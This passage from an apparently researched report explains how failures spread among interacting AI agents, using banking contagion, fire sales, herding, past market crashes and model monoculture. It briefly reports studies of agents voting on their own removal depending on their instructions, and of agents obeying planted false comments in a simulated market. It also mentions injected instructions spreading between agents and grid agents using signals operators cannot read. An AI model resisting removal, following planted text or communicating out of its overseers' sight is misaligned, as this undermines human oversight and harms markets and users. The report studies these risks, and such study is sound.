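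Longer reasoning raised survival on the harshest lake to 27.5%, but every group that survived had lost members. Starting with 100 tons in savings raised survival equally, and nearly all of those surviving groups kept all five members. More reasoning thus helped some groups settle the conflict, while savings mostly removed it. Almost three quarters of groups still failed in both cases, and Rehm cites other studies in which stronger reasoning made models less cooperative.

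The agents' willingness to accept their own removal also depended strongly on their instructions. Under the same scarcity, 91% voted to remove themselves after reading a sentence about duty to the community, compared with 2.5% after one about acting in their own interest. A firm that sends an agent to compete for customers or supplies will usually want it to put the firm's interests first, and a more capable model may be better at doing so.

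## How does one failure spread through a network?

Economists call it contagion when one participant's losses or mistakes cause others to fail. Among banks, contagion spreads through unpaid debts, falling prices and shared information, and each of these has a counterpart among AI agents.

### Unpaid debts

Suppose A owes B 100, while B owes C 100 and has other assets of 20. If A pays in full, B has 120 and can pay C. If A can pay only 60, B has 80, pays all of it to C, and C loses 20. B's spare 20 absorbs half of A's shortfall, but B still fails, meaning it cannot pay its debts in full.

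Working along the chain like this is impossible when debts run in a circle, because what each firm can pay depends on what the others pay it. Eisenberg and Noe (2001), in *Systemic Risk in Financial Systems*, solved for all the payments at once. In their model, a firm pays its debts in full if it can. Otherwise it pays out everything it has, in proportion to what it owes each creditor. The total payment by firm i is therefore

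pᵢ = the smaller of (i's total debts) and (i's other assets + payments i receives).

For example, suppose A owes B 100 and has other assets of 20. B owes 60 to A and 60 to an outside creditor, and has other assets of 10. If B paid in full, A would have 80 and pay it all to B. B would then have 90, less than the 120 it owes, so it could pay each creditor only 45. That would leave A with 65 to pay B, and so on. The payments shrink towards totals of 50 from A and 60 from B. These amounts are consistent because B pays 30 to each creditor, and A adds its own 20 to the 30 it receives.

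Eisenberg and Noe proved that a consistent set of payments always exists and that, under mild conditions, there is only one. There is more than one when, for example, two firms owe each other 100 and have no other money. The payments are consistent if both firms pay in full, but also if neither pays anything.

Failed orders between agents can follow the same arithmetic. Suppose a factory's agent promises 100 televisions to a wholesaler's agent, which has promised 100 to a shop and keeps 20 in stock. If the factory delivers 60, the wholesaler can deliver 80, and the shop is 20 short. But a shortage of goods can be more disruptive than a shortage of money, because a manufacturer that receives every part except one may be unable to build anything.

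### Why links that absorb small losses spread large ones

Now suppose A owes 50 each to B and D, which each have a buffer of 20. If A falls 40 short, B and D lose 20 each and both survive, whereas B would have failed if A had owed it the whole 100. If A falls 80 short, B and D lose 40 each and both fail, though D would have been safe if A had owed everything to B.

Allen and Gale (2000) showed in *Financial Contagion* how links between banks can contain a small crisis. In their model, banks in four regions hold cash, long-term investments that lose value if sold early, and deposits in other regions' banks. A region that runs short of cash can withdraw its deposits from a region with plenty. This doesn't work when the whole system is short of cash, because two banks that each withdraw 100 from the other have no more cash than before. Some banks then have to sell long-term investments at a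 loss.

Allen and Gale found that a shock could spread through a network of banks in which each region was linked only to its neighbours, even though a fully linked network withstood the same shock. In the fully linked network, every region holds deposits in all the others, so each sells a few assets and the crisis goes no further. In the other, the troubled region's neighbours bear the loss and may fail, which puts their own neighbours at risk. Banks further away sell nothing until the crisis reaches them.

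Large losses reverse this advantage, as Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi (2015), in *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks*, proved. Their banks owe equal amounts to one another, and each must first pay outsiders such as depositors and staff. One bank then suffers a loss. The critical size of that loss is n × s, where n is the number of banks and s is each bank's spare cash. Suppose there are ten banks, each with 20 to spare and debts of 200 to other banks. Under the model's rules, the number of failures is:

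| Loss at one bank | Ring: each bank owes only the next | All ten owe one another | Two separate groups of five, fully linked inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 150 | 7 | 1 | 5 |
| 250 | 10 | 10 | 5 |

For ten linked banks, the critical loss is 200. If one bank loses 150, it uses its own 20 and is still 130 short, so each of the other nine loses about 14. If it loses 250, each of the others loses more than 20, and all ten fail. Separate groups of five do worse after a loss of 150, because five banks have only 100 to spare between them. They do better after a loss of 250, because the loss cannot spread to the other group and more of it falls on the first bank's depositors and staff instead.

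So no network is safest against every loss. Acemoglu and colleagues also showed that larger debts between banks make any of these networks more fragile. Agents could have an effect similar to that of denser lending, because software can split an order among dozens of suppliers at little cost. Buyers would then be better protected when one supplier fell slightly short, but a very large failure could reach more of them.

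### Falling prices

Firms that owe each other nothing can still pass losses to each other if they own the same assets. Suppose a fund buys shares worth 100 with 20 of its own money and 80 it borrowed, and its lender lets it hold shares worth at most five times its own money. If the price falls by 4%, the shares are worth 96 and the fund's own money shrinks to 16. It may now hold only 80, so it must sell shares worth 16 and repay part of the loan. If that sale lowers the price by another 2.5%, the remaining shares are worth 78 and the fund's own money falls to 14. The limit is now 70, so the fund must sell another 8.

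Such forced selling is called a fire sale. Every other owner of the shares loses money too, and those that have borrowed may also have to sell. In this example the second sale is half the size of the first, so the selling gradually stops. If the first sale had lowered the price by 5%, the fund would have lost 4 again and had to sell another 16. How far the price falls depends largely on how many buyers there are.

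Brunnermeier and Pedersen (2009), in *Market Liquidity and Funding Liquidity*, call this a loss spiral and describe a second loop that strengthens it. The margin is the part of the price that a borrower must fund with its own money, 20% in the example. When a price drops, lenders may be unable to tell whether the asset has lost value or buyers are temporarily scarce, so they expect more large price movements and raise the margin to protect themselves. If the lender had raised it to 25% after the first fall, the fund could have held shares worth only 64 and would have had to sell 32 instead of 16. In the crash of October 1987, the margin on one type of share-index contract rose from $5,000 to $15,000.

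Lenders that know a price fall is temporary can lower the margin instead, which steadies the market. But Brunnermeier and Pedersen also showed that a market can change abruptly. A small loss hardly affects traders' ability to buy while they have plenty of money, but once they run low enough, another small loss can leave the market with high margins and few buyers. A long calm period is therefore weak evidence that a market is safe.

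An AI agent can join a fire sale without borrowing. If its owner tells it to sell whenever a share falls by 5%, it will sell when the price drops that far, just as a fund does when it reaches its lender's limit. Other agents may have instructions to sell at 6% or 7%, so each round of selling can trigger the next. Unlike a fund that has reached its lender's limit, the owner of an agent that hasn't borrowed can cancel the instruction and wait for the price to recover.

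### When it is rational to copy others

A mistake can spread through information even when nobody owes money and no price changes. One way is herding, which means copying others instead of acting on one's own evidence. In 1992 the economist Abhijit Banerjee and, separately, Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch showed that herding can be rational.

Suppose purchasing agents decide one after another whether to accept a new supplier, which is equally likely to be good or bad. Each agent runs a private check that is right two times in three. It also sees the earlier agents' decisions, but not their check results. A favourable check doubles the odds that the supplier is good, and an unfavourable one halves them.

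The first agent follows its own check. So does the second, even if the two results conflict and leave the odds at 1 to 1. Suppose both accept the supplier, and the third agent's check is unfavourable. The odds that the supplier is good are 2 × 2 × ½, or 2 to 1, so the third agent should accept it too. The fourth learns nothing from this decision, because the third would have accepted whatever its check showed. The fourth is therefore in the same position and also accepts, as does every agent after it.

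Such a herd has a one in five chance of being wrong, because the first two checks are both right with probability 4/9 and both wrong with probability 1/9, and if they disagree, the process starts again. Each agent decides sensibly, but the group leaves nearly all of its evidence unused. If 101 agents had instead pooled their checks and followed the majority, they would have been wrong less than once in a thousand times.

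Copying is rational only while the evidence behind the other agents' choices outweighs an agent's own. In this example, an agent whose check was right more than 80% of the time should still follow that check. The herd would also be much less likely to go wrong if agents shared their evidence along with their decisions.

*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) describes a scenario, developed at the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, in which a welfare office's agent wrongly labels an applicant "high risk". Other offices' agents receive the label without the data behind it, treat it as fact and base their own decisions on it. Those decisions then look like independent confirmation. The scenario draws on SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud, whose risk assessments could be passed to other agencies without the person's knowledge. Darius and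 colleagues knew of no welfare system that already used interacting agents, so their extension of the Dutch case is a forecast.

Another of their scenarios combines herding with price changes. An optimistic forecast leads trading agents to buy electricity contracts, which raises the price. Trend-following agents then buy because the price is rising, the trade press reports the rise, and agents that read the news buy more. Then bad news or a wave of selling causes a crash. Copying is harder to justify here than in the supplier example, because each purchase makes the next one more expensive. Darius and colleagues accept that agents would not follow a trend forever, and that agents betting against it could steady the price. They also cite research that found herding in energy markets during extreme swings in the oil price, but they do not estimate how likely such a bubble is.

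### Errors passed from one agent to another

An agent may also repeat a mistake because it takes another agent's output as fact. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) argues that language-model agents usually accept such errors without the check a person might make, so a small mistake grows at every step. Experiments only partly support this claim.

In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran 500 chains in which each model received the original question and all the earlier answers, then wrote its own. They used GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3 70B, and scored each answer on how far its claims lacked support from reference facts. In chains of three, this score fell from 0.422 for the first answer to 0.272 for the last, as later models removed more unsupported material than they added. But factual accuracy also fell, from 0.789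 to 0.769, so the chains lost some correct information too.

The questions covered general subjects such as science, so later models could check the answers against what they had learned in training. A shop's agent can't check a report from a supplier's agent that 60 televisions have left the warehouse in the same way. Errors in such reports may therefore go uncorrected more often than errors did in these chains.

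Errors can grow or shrink depending on how readily agents pass them on and how often they correct them. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) expresses this with a formula resembling those for epidemics. An error initially spreads if

β × ρ > δ,

where β measures how easily an agent picks up an error from another, ρ how densely the agents are connected, and δ how quickly they correct errors. If every agent hears from every other, ρ is the number of agents minus one. With β at 0.1 and δ at 0.3, an error dies out among three agents (0.2 is less than 0.3) but spreads among five (0.4 is more). The fitted model closely matched the spread of errors in networks of several shapes, including chains and groups with one central agent.

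Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, predicted the damage in more detail. They inserted errors into six arrangements of agents, such as chains, votes and debates, and compared each run with one that had no inserted error. This let them estimate how much of a change in an agent's input carried over to its output. They could then multiply these estimates along each path and add the results. For example, if one agent passes on 50% of a change and the next passes on 80% of what it receives, that path carries 40%. A second path that carries 30% brings the total to 70%.

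The method ranked set-ups by their sensitivity to errors fairly accurately. Its average rank correlation with the measured results was 0.84 (1 is a perfect match), compared with 0.47 for a statistical model that predicted the final effect directly. When Yu and colleagues used the method to pick one agent and gave it relevant documents, the group's accuracy rose by 19 percentage points on average. Tests of single agents can therefore help predict a group's failures, provided they measure how an agent reacts to bad input. But Yu and colleagues also knew which agent received whose messages, which nobody knows in an open market.

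Much larger figures for error growth need careful interpretation. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) defines an amplification factor as a group's error rate divided by that of a single agent. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) cites factors of 17.2 for agents that work independently and 4.4 for agents with a central coordinator. An error rate cannot exceed 100%, so a factor of 17.2 is possible only if the single agent fails less than 6% of the time. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* also defines a separate factor for the extra computing work that poor coordination causes, and the 17.2 may measure that instead.

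A coordinator can catch agents' errors before they spoil the result. Suppose ten agents each do one part of a job, each has a 5% chance of error, and any error spoils the result. The job then fails 40% of the time. If a coordinator catches three quarters of the errors, the job fails about 12% of the time.

People can't act as that coordinator if they don't understand the agents' messages. In the electricity-grid scenario that Darius and colleagues describe, agents that balance supply and demand develop their own compact signals, which operators cannot interpret, so a faulty signal could spread from agent to agent and cause a blackout. Attackers can also plant instructions in text that one agent reads and passes on to others.

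### Where the comparison with banks fails

Most agents owe no debts of their own. When an agent places an order, its principal owes the money, so a failed agent does not default as a bank does. Its mistakes instead reach others through the principal's money, goods and promises. A spending limit can therefore keep the loss small, as when a brokerage lets an agent use only the money in a separate account.

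Agents are also much easier to replace than banks. A bank that has lost its capital needs new money, whereas a firm can restart a crashed agent or run another copy. But restarting an agent doesn't cancel the orders it already placed, and a copy will have the same faults. If other agents have stored a false message, they may also send it back to the restarted agent.

Designers can sometimes avoid the dependence that makes bank failures contagious. *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (2026) describes a research system in which agents publish findings to a shared store and never wait for a particular agent. Adding an agent that failed at every step hardly affected the results. Seven healthy agents scored 19.4% on a difficult search test with or without it. But the failing agent only returned error messages. One that published believable falsehoods could do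 more harm, because the others build on what they find in the store.

Agents can also keep trading before a loss is known, whereas Eisenberg and Noe's model settles all debts at once. In the first example, if B's agent spends the spare 20 before it learns that A will pay only 60, B has 60 left for C, which loses 40 instead of 20. American share trades usually settle on the next business day, so an agent can make thousands of further decisions based on money that may never arrive. Speed helps when a supplier fails, because a buyer's agent can look for another within seconds, but only if another supplier still has the goods.

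## What happened when earlier automated markets failed?

Stock markets have the longest record of programs reacting to one another, because large investors began automating their selling in the 1980s. The programs ran as written in all four of the best-documented failures: the crash of October 1987, a week of losses at similar funds in August 2007, the plunge and rebound of 6 May 2010, and the runaway software that nearly destroyed the trading firm Knight Capital in August 2012.

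### October 1987: selling by formula

The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, fell 31% between the close of trading on 13 October 1987 and the close on 19 October. It fell 22.6% on the last day alone. The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), often called the Brady commission, traced the start of the fall to an unexpectedly large trade deficit and a tax bill that would have discouraged corporate takeovers. It identified portfolio insurance as a main reason the fall became a crash.

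Portfolio insurance is a rule for selling shares as prices drop, meant to keep a fund's losses within a chosen limit. Suppose a fund has $100 million and wants to keep at least $75 million. It starts with $25 million above that floor. A simple version of the rule is to hold three times this excess, or $75 million, in shares and the rest in cash. If share prices fall 10%, the shares are worth $67.5 million and the whole fund $92.5 million. The excess is now $17.5 million, so the fund may hold only $52.5 million in shares and must sell $15 million of them. These sales have the same effect on prices as a fire sale, though no lender forces the fund to sell.

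Portfolio insurance protected a fund only if other investors would buy whatever the fund had to sell, at close to the current price. Despite the name, nobody had promised to pay for losses. One fund could reasonably assume it would find buyers, but by October 1987 investors had put $60–90 billion under portfolio insurance. The task force wrote of an "illusion of liquidity" (liquidity is the ease of trading without moving the price much). Pension funds had also bought more shares during the boom because they expected the strategy to let them sell in time.

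By the weekend before the crash, the insurers had sold less than $4 billion of shares, when a typical formula required them to sell at least $12 billion after the 10% fall up to Friday. One adviser told a client to sell 70% of its remaining shares on Monday. Other traders could work out that more selling was coming, so they sold first and hoped to buy back more cheaply.

Most insurers sold index futures, contracts whose value follows a share index, because these were quicker and cheaper to trade than hundreds of separate shares. When futures became cheaper than the shares, arbitrageurs bought futures and sold shares, which spread the selling from the futures market in Chicago to the stock market in New York. On Monday insurers sold futures equivalent to $4 billion of shares, over 40% of the volume excluding trades by the exchange's own dealers. Three of them also sold nearly $2 billion of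 shares directly. From about 2 p.m., delays in the New York Stock Exchange's order system drove many arbitrageurs away. Futures then fell far below share prices, the gap deterred potential share buyers, and the Dow lost almost 300 points in the last 75 minutes.

Early on Tuesday, the Federal Reserve, America's central bank, promised to supply the financial system with cash. Prices rose for half an hour, then the insurers resumed selling and futures fell 27% by 12:15 p.m., when the Chicago exchange suspended trading in them. The Dow gained 125 points in the next 45 minutes, then lost almost 100 in the half hour after futures reopened. The lasting recovery came in the afternoon, as large companies announced they would buy back their own shares.

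How much portfolio insurance contributed to the crash is still disputed. *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes* (Kyle and Obizhaeva, 2023) quotes Leland and Rubinstein, the academics most closely associated with the strategy, who pointed out that portfolio insurers' sales on 19 October came to only 0.2% of the value of American shares. They doubted that selling one share in 500 could lower prices by a fifth. By the usual rule of thumb, under which selling 1% of a company's shares lowers the price by 1%, the insurers' sales over the whole crash should have lowered prices by about 0.6%.

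Kyle and Obizhaeva reply that estimates from single companies can't be applied to the whole market without adjustment. They calculate that trading in the whole market runs about 225 times faster than in a typical share, so selling 5% of one day's volume in index futures is like selling 5% of a single company's daily volume every day for 225 days. Their formula gives a fall of 17% for 1987, about half of the 32% they set out to explain. They suggest that the breakdown of the order system may account for some of the rest.

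The formula has a mixed record. It predicted an 11% fall from a French bank's forced sales in 2008, when prices fell 9%, but a 46% fall in the crash of 1929, when they fell 25%. Kyle also served on the task force's staff. London's share index was down 10% by midday on Monday, before New York had opened, which is hard to blame on American portfolio insurers alone. Half is only a reasonable guess at their share of the crash.

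### August 2007: the same shares in many funds

In the week of 6 August 2007, several funds that picked shares by computer suffered the worst losses in their history, and no news explained them. These funds bought shares that their models rated as cheap and "shorted" ones that looked expensive, borrowing and selling them in the hope of buying them back for less. The two positions were about equal in size, so a rise or fall in the whole market should hardly have affected the funds.

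Suppose two such funds each have $100 million of their own money, $400 million of share A and a $400 million short position in share B. A lender forces the first fund to shrink, so it sells A and buys back B. If A falls 2% and B rises 2%, the second fund loses $16 million, or 16% of its own money, although the market average has barely moved. The second fund may then have to sell A and buy B too.

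In *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, Khandani and Lo (2007) suspected that a large fund or a bank's trading desk had to sell quickly, perhaps because a lender demanded more money or the owner wanted less risk. To test the idea, they simulated a simple strategy that bought the previous day's worst-performing shares and shorted the best. With $2 of positions for every $1 of its own money, the strategy lost 6.85% from Tuesday to Thursday and gained 5.92% on Friday. With $8 of positions, the loss would have been about 27% and the gain about 24%. A fund that cut its positions on Thursday to satisfy its lender therefore took the loss and missed most of the recovery.

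Falling returns may explain why funds borrowed so much. Before trading costs, the simulated strategy earned an average of 1.38% a day in 1995 but only 0.13% in 2007, as more money pursued the same opportunities. Funds could maintain their old returns by borrowing more, which left them more exposed to one another.

In a second paper, Khandani and Lo (2011) used records of individual trades to date the selling to two bursts, on the morning of 1 August and from the opening on 6 August until 1 p.m. They also simulated market-making, which means standing ready to buy from sellers and sell to buyers. This strategy lost money that week but made money before and after, which suggests that the firms that usually absorb such selling stopped doing so from 8 August. The evidence is indirect, because they did not have the funds' own trading records and could not name the first seller. But a forced sale,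 unlike bad news, would explain both the heavy losses in an otherwise fairly calm market and the rebound within days.

The funds' risk models had not allowed for this. Khandani and Lo quote Goldman Sachs's finance chief, David Viniar, describing "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". If returns followed a bell curve, nobody should expect even one such day in the history of the universe. The models were based on past price movements, from a time when no large fund with the same shares was selling everything at once. The following Monday, Goldman and outside investors put $3 billion into one of the bank's damaged funds.

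### 6 May 2010: a seller that ignored the price

At 2:32 p.m. on 6 May 2010, when investors were already nervous, an American fund company began to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion. E-Minis are futures on the S&P 500 share index. The press later identified the company as Waddell & Reed. Its program aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. The American market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), named this order as the trigger in their joint report that September.

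The program's rule of selling 9% of the previous minute's volume was dangerous because volume can rise without any new buyers. If 10,000 contracts change hands in one minute, the program sells 900 in the next. If fast traders then double the volume by trading the same contracts among themselves, it sells 1,800.

*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) used confidential records to show that contracts did circulate in this way. Among more than 15,000 accounts, it identified 16 high-frequency traders, whose programs trade very often and hold few contracts for long. In fourteen seconds near the bottom, they traded over 27,000 contracts, about half of total volume, while their combined holdings changed by only 200. By then, offers to buy had fallen from about 100,000 contracts that morning to about 1,000.

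At 2:45:28 the Chicago exchange automatically halted E-Mini trading for five seconds. The price had fallen 5.1% in 13 minutes. Over the next 23 minutes it rose 6.4%, even though the fund company's program sold about half of its contracts during the recovery.

Many individual shares were still falling. The consulting firm Accenture fell from $39.98 at 2:46 to one cent at 2:49 and was back at $39.51 by 2:50. *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash* (Berman, 2010), by an SEC official who worked on the inquiry, describes what trading firms told investigators. Many said they had limits on losses or positions that stopped their programs, at different times in different firms. They also could not tell whether the prices on their screens were real or a data fault, and thought it safer to stop in either case. When Procter & Gamble was down 23%, there were too few buyers to keep the loss from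 reaching 36%. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels.

Researchers disagree about the cause. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the fast traders did not start the fall, since they behaved much as they had on the three days before. But their normal behaviour made it worse. When few contracts are left at the current price, fast traders race to take them before the price moves. On the earlier days they made 34% of all purchases that accepted a seller's posted price, but 58% of the last 100 such purchases before a price rise. Slower dealers lose money in these races and become less willing to hold contracts, so the market is less able to absorb a large sale. Kirilenko and colleagues could not measure that cost directly, because the CFTC cut off academic access to the data.

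The order's size alone cannot explain the crash. The formula that Kyle and Obizhaeva applied to the 1987 crash gives a fall of only 0.6% for 2010, about an eighth of the actual fall. They suggest that the speed of the selling accounts for some of the difference.

In 2015 the American government blamed part of the crash on Navinder Sarao, a London trader accused of "spoofing", or placing orders and cancelling them before anyone can accept them. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, examined every E-Mini order to the millisecond and found that large orders placed well away from the current price, as Sarao's were, had almost no effect on later prices. They judged it highly unlikely that Sarao caused the crash and supported the regulators' original account, though they could not rule out that some program had reacted to the false orders. Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing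 in 2016, but his plea did not establish whether the spoofing contributed to the crash.

Menkveld and Yueshen (2019) found suggestive evidence that arbitrage between markets broke down, so the seller could reach only the buyers in Chicago. In an INSEAD Knowledge article about the study, they wrote that the true cause is still not understood. That seems too pessimistic, because the large order fits both the timing and the trading records, and the disagreement is mostly about why the market absorbed it so badly.

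It is less certain that the five-second pause ended the fall. Aldrich and colleagues noticed that during the crash, reports of trades in a large fund tracking the same index arrived later and later. Shortly after the pause, the delay reached 90 seconds and the reports began to carry a warning label. Prices recovered immediately afterwards. Traders may have returned because the label let them tell old prices from new ones again.

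### August 2012: Knight Capital

Knight Capital, which handled about a tenth of American share trading, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes on the morning of 1 August 2012. An SEC order of October 2013 describes how it happened.

Knight had written new code for a trading programme that the New York Stock Exchange was opening that day, but a technician copied it to only seven of eight servers. The new code reused a switch that had once turned on an old function. Knight had stopped using that function in 2003 but never deleted it, and it was still on the eighth server. An earlier change had also disconnected the counter that the function used to detect when an order was complete, so when customers' orders reached that server, the function kept sending new orders to the market.

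Knight made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks while processing 212 customer orders. It ended up holding $3.5 billion of some stocks and owing $3.15 billion of others. Staff first made things worse by removing the new code, which they thought was at fault, from the seven healthy servers. This turned on the old function there too. Before the market opened, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 e-mails mentioning the error, but the messages were not designed as alerts and nobody acted on them. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but nothing blocked orders that exceeded it. The SEC fined Knight $12 million for these missing controls.

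The damage stayed mostly inside Knight because no other firm was running the same code or had to sell when Knight lost money. Knight's losses were largely gains for whoever traded with it. Some outsiders were harmed, though. In 37 of the shares, Knight made more than half of all trades while the price moved by over 10%, and the exchange cancelled trades in only six. Knight also survived long enough to pay what it owed. Share trades took three business days to settle at the time, and investors put $400 million into Knight within the week. If Knight had failed before paying, its debts could have spread the loss to others.

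### Speed, debt and shared strategies

| | Shared strategy | Speed | Leverage (positions financed by debt) | Human intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **October 1987** | Yes: portfolio insurance | Days | Not the main cause; formulas forced the selling | Futures halt, central bank support, share buybacks |
| **August 2007** | Yes: similar long and short positions | Days | High | Funds cut positions; investors added money |
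| **May 2010** | Partly: fast traders reacted alike | Minutes | Not the main cause; the seller was protecting shares it owned | None during the fall; an automatic pause, then cancelled trades |
| **August 2012** | No | 45 minutes | Large positions taken by accident | First repair made it worse; investors rescued the firm |

The 2007 losses took days and reached many funds, while Knight's took less than an hour and reached few others, so speed did not determine how far the damage spread. A shared strategy seems to matter more, because it makes one participant's selling a reason for others to sell. Speed mainly affects whether people can intervene in time, and Knight's failure shows that even 45 minutes may be too short for staff who don't yet know what has gone wrong.

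### Cheaper trading on ordinary days

Automated trading has also saved investors money. Investors usually buy at a slightly higher price than they could sell at, and dealers earn the difference, called the spread. The New York Stock Exchange automated its price quotes in stages in 2003, which let Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld compare shares that had already switched with shares that had not (*Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?*, 2011). They found that more automated trading narrowed the spread for large companies but had no clear effect for small ones. They left open whether the benefit would last in a falling market, because prices were mostly rising in those years.

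Brogaard, Hendershott and Riordan found in *High-Frequency Trading and Price Discovery* (2014) that fast traders usually pushed prices towards their lasting level and traded against temporary errors, even on the most volatile days in their sample. Fast traders did not steady prices in this way during the May 2010 crash. Berman reported that 17 high-frequency firms made 40–50% of share trades by value on the day of the crash, took about as much liquidity as they supplied, and traded much less after 2:45 p.m., when buyers were most needed.

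Both findings can be true, because a dealer that profits from thousands of small trades has good reason to stop when one trade could ruin it. Cheap trading in normal times is therefore a real benefit but poor evidence of how a market will cope with a very large sale. It may even add to the danger if it convinces investors that they can always sell, as the pension funds believed in 1987.

### From fixed rules to agents that reason

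The earlier programs followed fixed rules in one kind of market. A language-model agent can reconsider its plan, which would have helped in some of these cases. An agent told to sell 75,000 contracts might have noticed that the price was collapsing without any news and waited, and one watching Knight's servers might have read the 97 e-mails.

Judgement helps less when nobody can tell what is happening. In May 2010, people as well as programs stopped trading, which was a prudent decision for each firm. Language-model agents with equally doubtful data could sensibly do the same, and the market would again lose its buyers.

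The ability to change plans and act across markets could also spread a failure. On 19 October 1987, one portfolio insurance client expected too much selling in futures, so it began to sell shares as well, in 13 batches of nearly $100 million each. This was reasonable for the client, but it added to the pressure on a second market. An agent with access to shares, currencies and online shops could make such a switch within seconds. The same access would let other agents buy wherever prices had fallen too far. Menkveld and Yueshen think this link between markets broke in 2010. Wider access could therefore make markets more or less stable, depending on whether most agents in a crisis need cash or have it to spend.

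One advantage of fixed formulas was that outsiders could calculate what they would do. The task force could estimate how many billions the insurers still had to sell, and so could the traders who sold ahead of them. An agent that adapts is harder to exploit in this way, but a regulator would also find it harder to predict a wave of selling. Firms may still prefer such agents. Hammond and colleagues expect systems that adapt while in use to outcompete both fixed programs and systems that wait for a person.

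Knight's near-failure is the least reassuring precedent. The faulty software release stayed inside one firm because no other firm used the code, but a language model supplier can send the same faulty update to thousands of firms in a day.

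## Would financial agents built on the same few models act alike?

When a hundred investors misjudge a share independently, some overrate it and others underrate it, so most of their errors cancel out. Agents that run on the same language model, or on models trained on much the same text, may all overrate the same share at the same time, in which case a hundred opinions give little more information than one.

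A short formula gives the size of the error that remains. Suppose n agents estimate a share's value, and each agent's error has variance v, which is the average squared error if the agents are right on average. Let r be the correlation between any two agents' errors: 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The variance of the agents' average error is

v × (1/n + r × (1 − 1/n)).

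The first term comes from errors that only one agent makes, and it shrinks as the number of agents grows. The second comes from errors that agents share, and it approaches r × v as agents are added. With 100 agents and r = 0, the variance is v/100, so the group's typical error is a tenth of a single agent's. With r = 0.5, the variance is 0.505v, and the typical error is 71% of a single agent's. A million such agents would reduce the variance only to about 0.5v, the same as for two independent agents.

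A group of agents can therefore become less accurate even as each agent becomes more accurate. Suppose a new model halves the variance of each agent's error, but r rises from 0 to 0.5 because every agent adopts it. For 100 agents, the variance of the average error rises from 0.01v to about 0.25v, so the group's typical error is five times as large. Prices depend on traders' combined actions, so the group's error matters more to the market than any one agent's accuracy.

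### Why firms still choose the shared model

Monoculture occurs when many agents rely on the same few models, data sources or suppliers. In 2021 the computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed that a shared algorithm can leave a group worse off even when the algorithm is more accurate than the judgement it replaces (cited in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, Kohli, 2026).

For example, suppose two funds each back one of twenty start-ups, only one of which will succeed, and a coin toss decides which fund chooses first. Each fund's own analysts pick the winner half the time. A commercial model ranks the winner first 65% of the time and second 8% of the time. If both funds rely on their own analysts, one of them backs the winner about 75% of the time, because the second fund finds it in about half the cases where the first fund misses it. If both use the model, one of them does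 so 73% of the time, because the second fund can only take the start-up the model ranks second.

Still, neither fund would give up the model. When both use it, each backs the winner 36.5% of the time, while a fund that went back to its analysts alone would do so only about 34% of the time. Each fund gains from using the model whatever the other does, but together they find fewer winners.

### How alike the models are

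In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) gave seven language models the same 64 trading situations. The situations differed in the gap between the share's price and its true value, the recent trend, volatility and analysts' opinions. The researchers removed the part of each model's trades explained by this gap and compared what was left. The variance of this remainder was 0.021 for a typical single model, and averaging over any number of models could not bring it below about 0.010, so r is close to one half.

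More capable models behaved more alike. Whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference, so a firm may gain little independence by changing suppliers. But these findings rest on only 21 overlapping pairs drawn from seven models. The remaining similarity also isn't all error, since a sensible trader might buy less when analysts are gloomy, and two sensible models would then hold back together. The same doubt applies to the 0.78 correlation Kohli cites between two leading models' measures of sentiment, because two models that both read the news correctly will also agree.

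Agents that act alike can even make prices more accurate. Ross and colleagues simulated a market in one asset, whose true value rose from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. As language-model agents replaced traders who bought and sold at random, the price stayed closer to the true value. In a second version, every agent read eight comments each round claiming that the stated value was 25–30% too high. With only language-model agents trading, the average pricing error reached five to seven times the baseline, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 traded in the right direction 42% of the time.

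This second result partly measures obedience, because the comments also told the agents to trade on the lower value. The random traders could not read the comments, so the comparison doesn't show whether people would have resisted them. It does show that one false report can make agents disrupt a market they would otherwise steady.

The correlation between agents on ordinary days may also be a poor guide to their behaviour in a crisis. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) describes a simulation in which several firms train agents on overlapping data towards similar goals. The agents' positions were about as correlated in stressed markets as in calm ones, but their risk of heavy losses at the same time rose from 39.2% to 79.3% because a common stress signal outweighed the small differences between them.

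### Selling rules and the number of models

Agents can also sell together because they follow similar rules, even if their models disagree. Kohli, an independent researcher, compared the two causes in a simulation published in October 2026. The simulated agents manage clients' savings in 20 large American shares and cash. Share prices depend on returns resampled from 1990 to 2022 and on the agents' own trades. In the main version, the agents manage 5% of the market.

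Half of the agents follow a volatility target, which limits how much their clients' savings may swing in value. If share prices swing twice as much as the target allows, these agents halve their holdings. Three agents in ten follow a drawdown rule, which makes them halve their holdings once a client's savings are more than 15% below their peak. Some agents follow both rules. Each rule protects an individual client, much as portfolio insurance was meant to protect a pension fund in 1987.

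The agents' opinions about shares come partly from their models and partly from their clients' circumstances. Apart from a tendency to follow recent trends, the average correlation between two agents' opinions is

r = (1 − h) × (c + (1 − c) × H).

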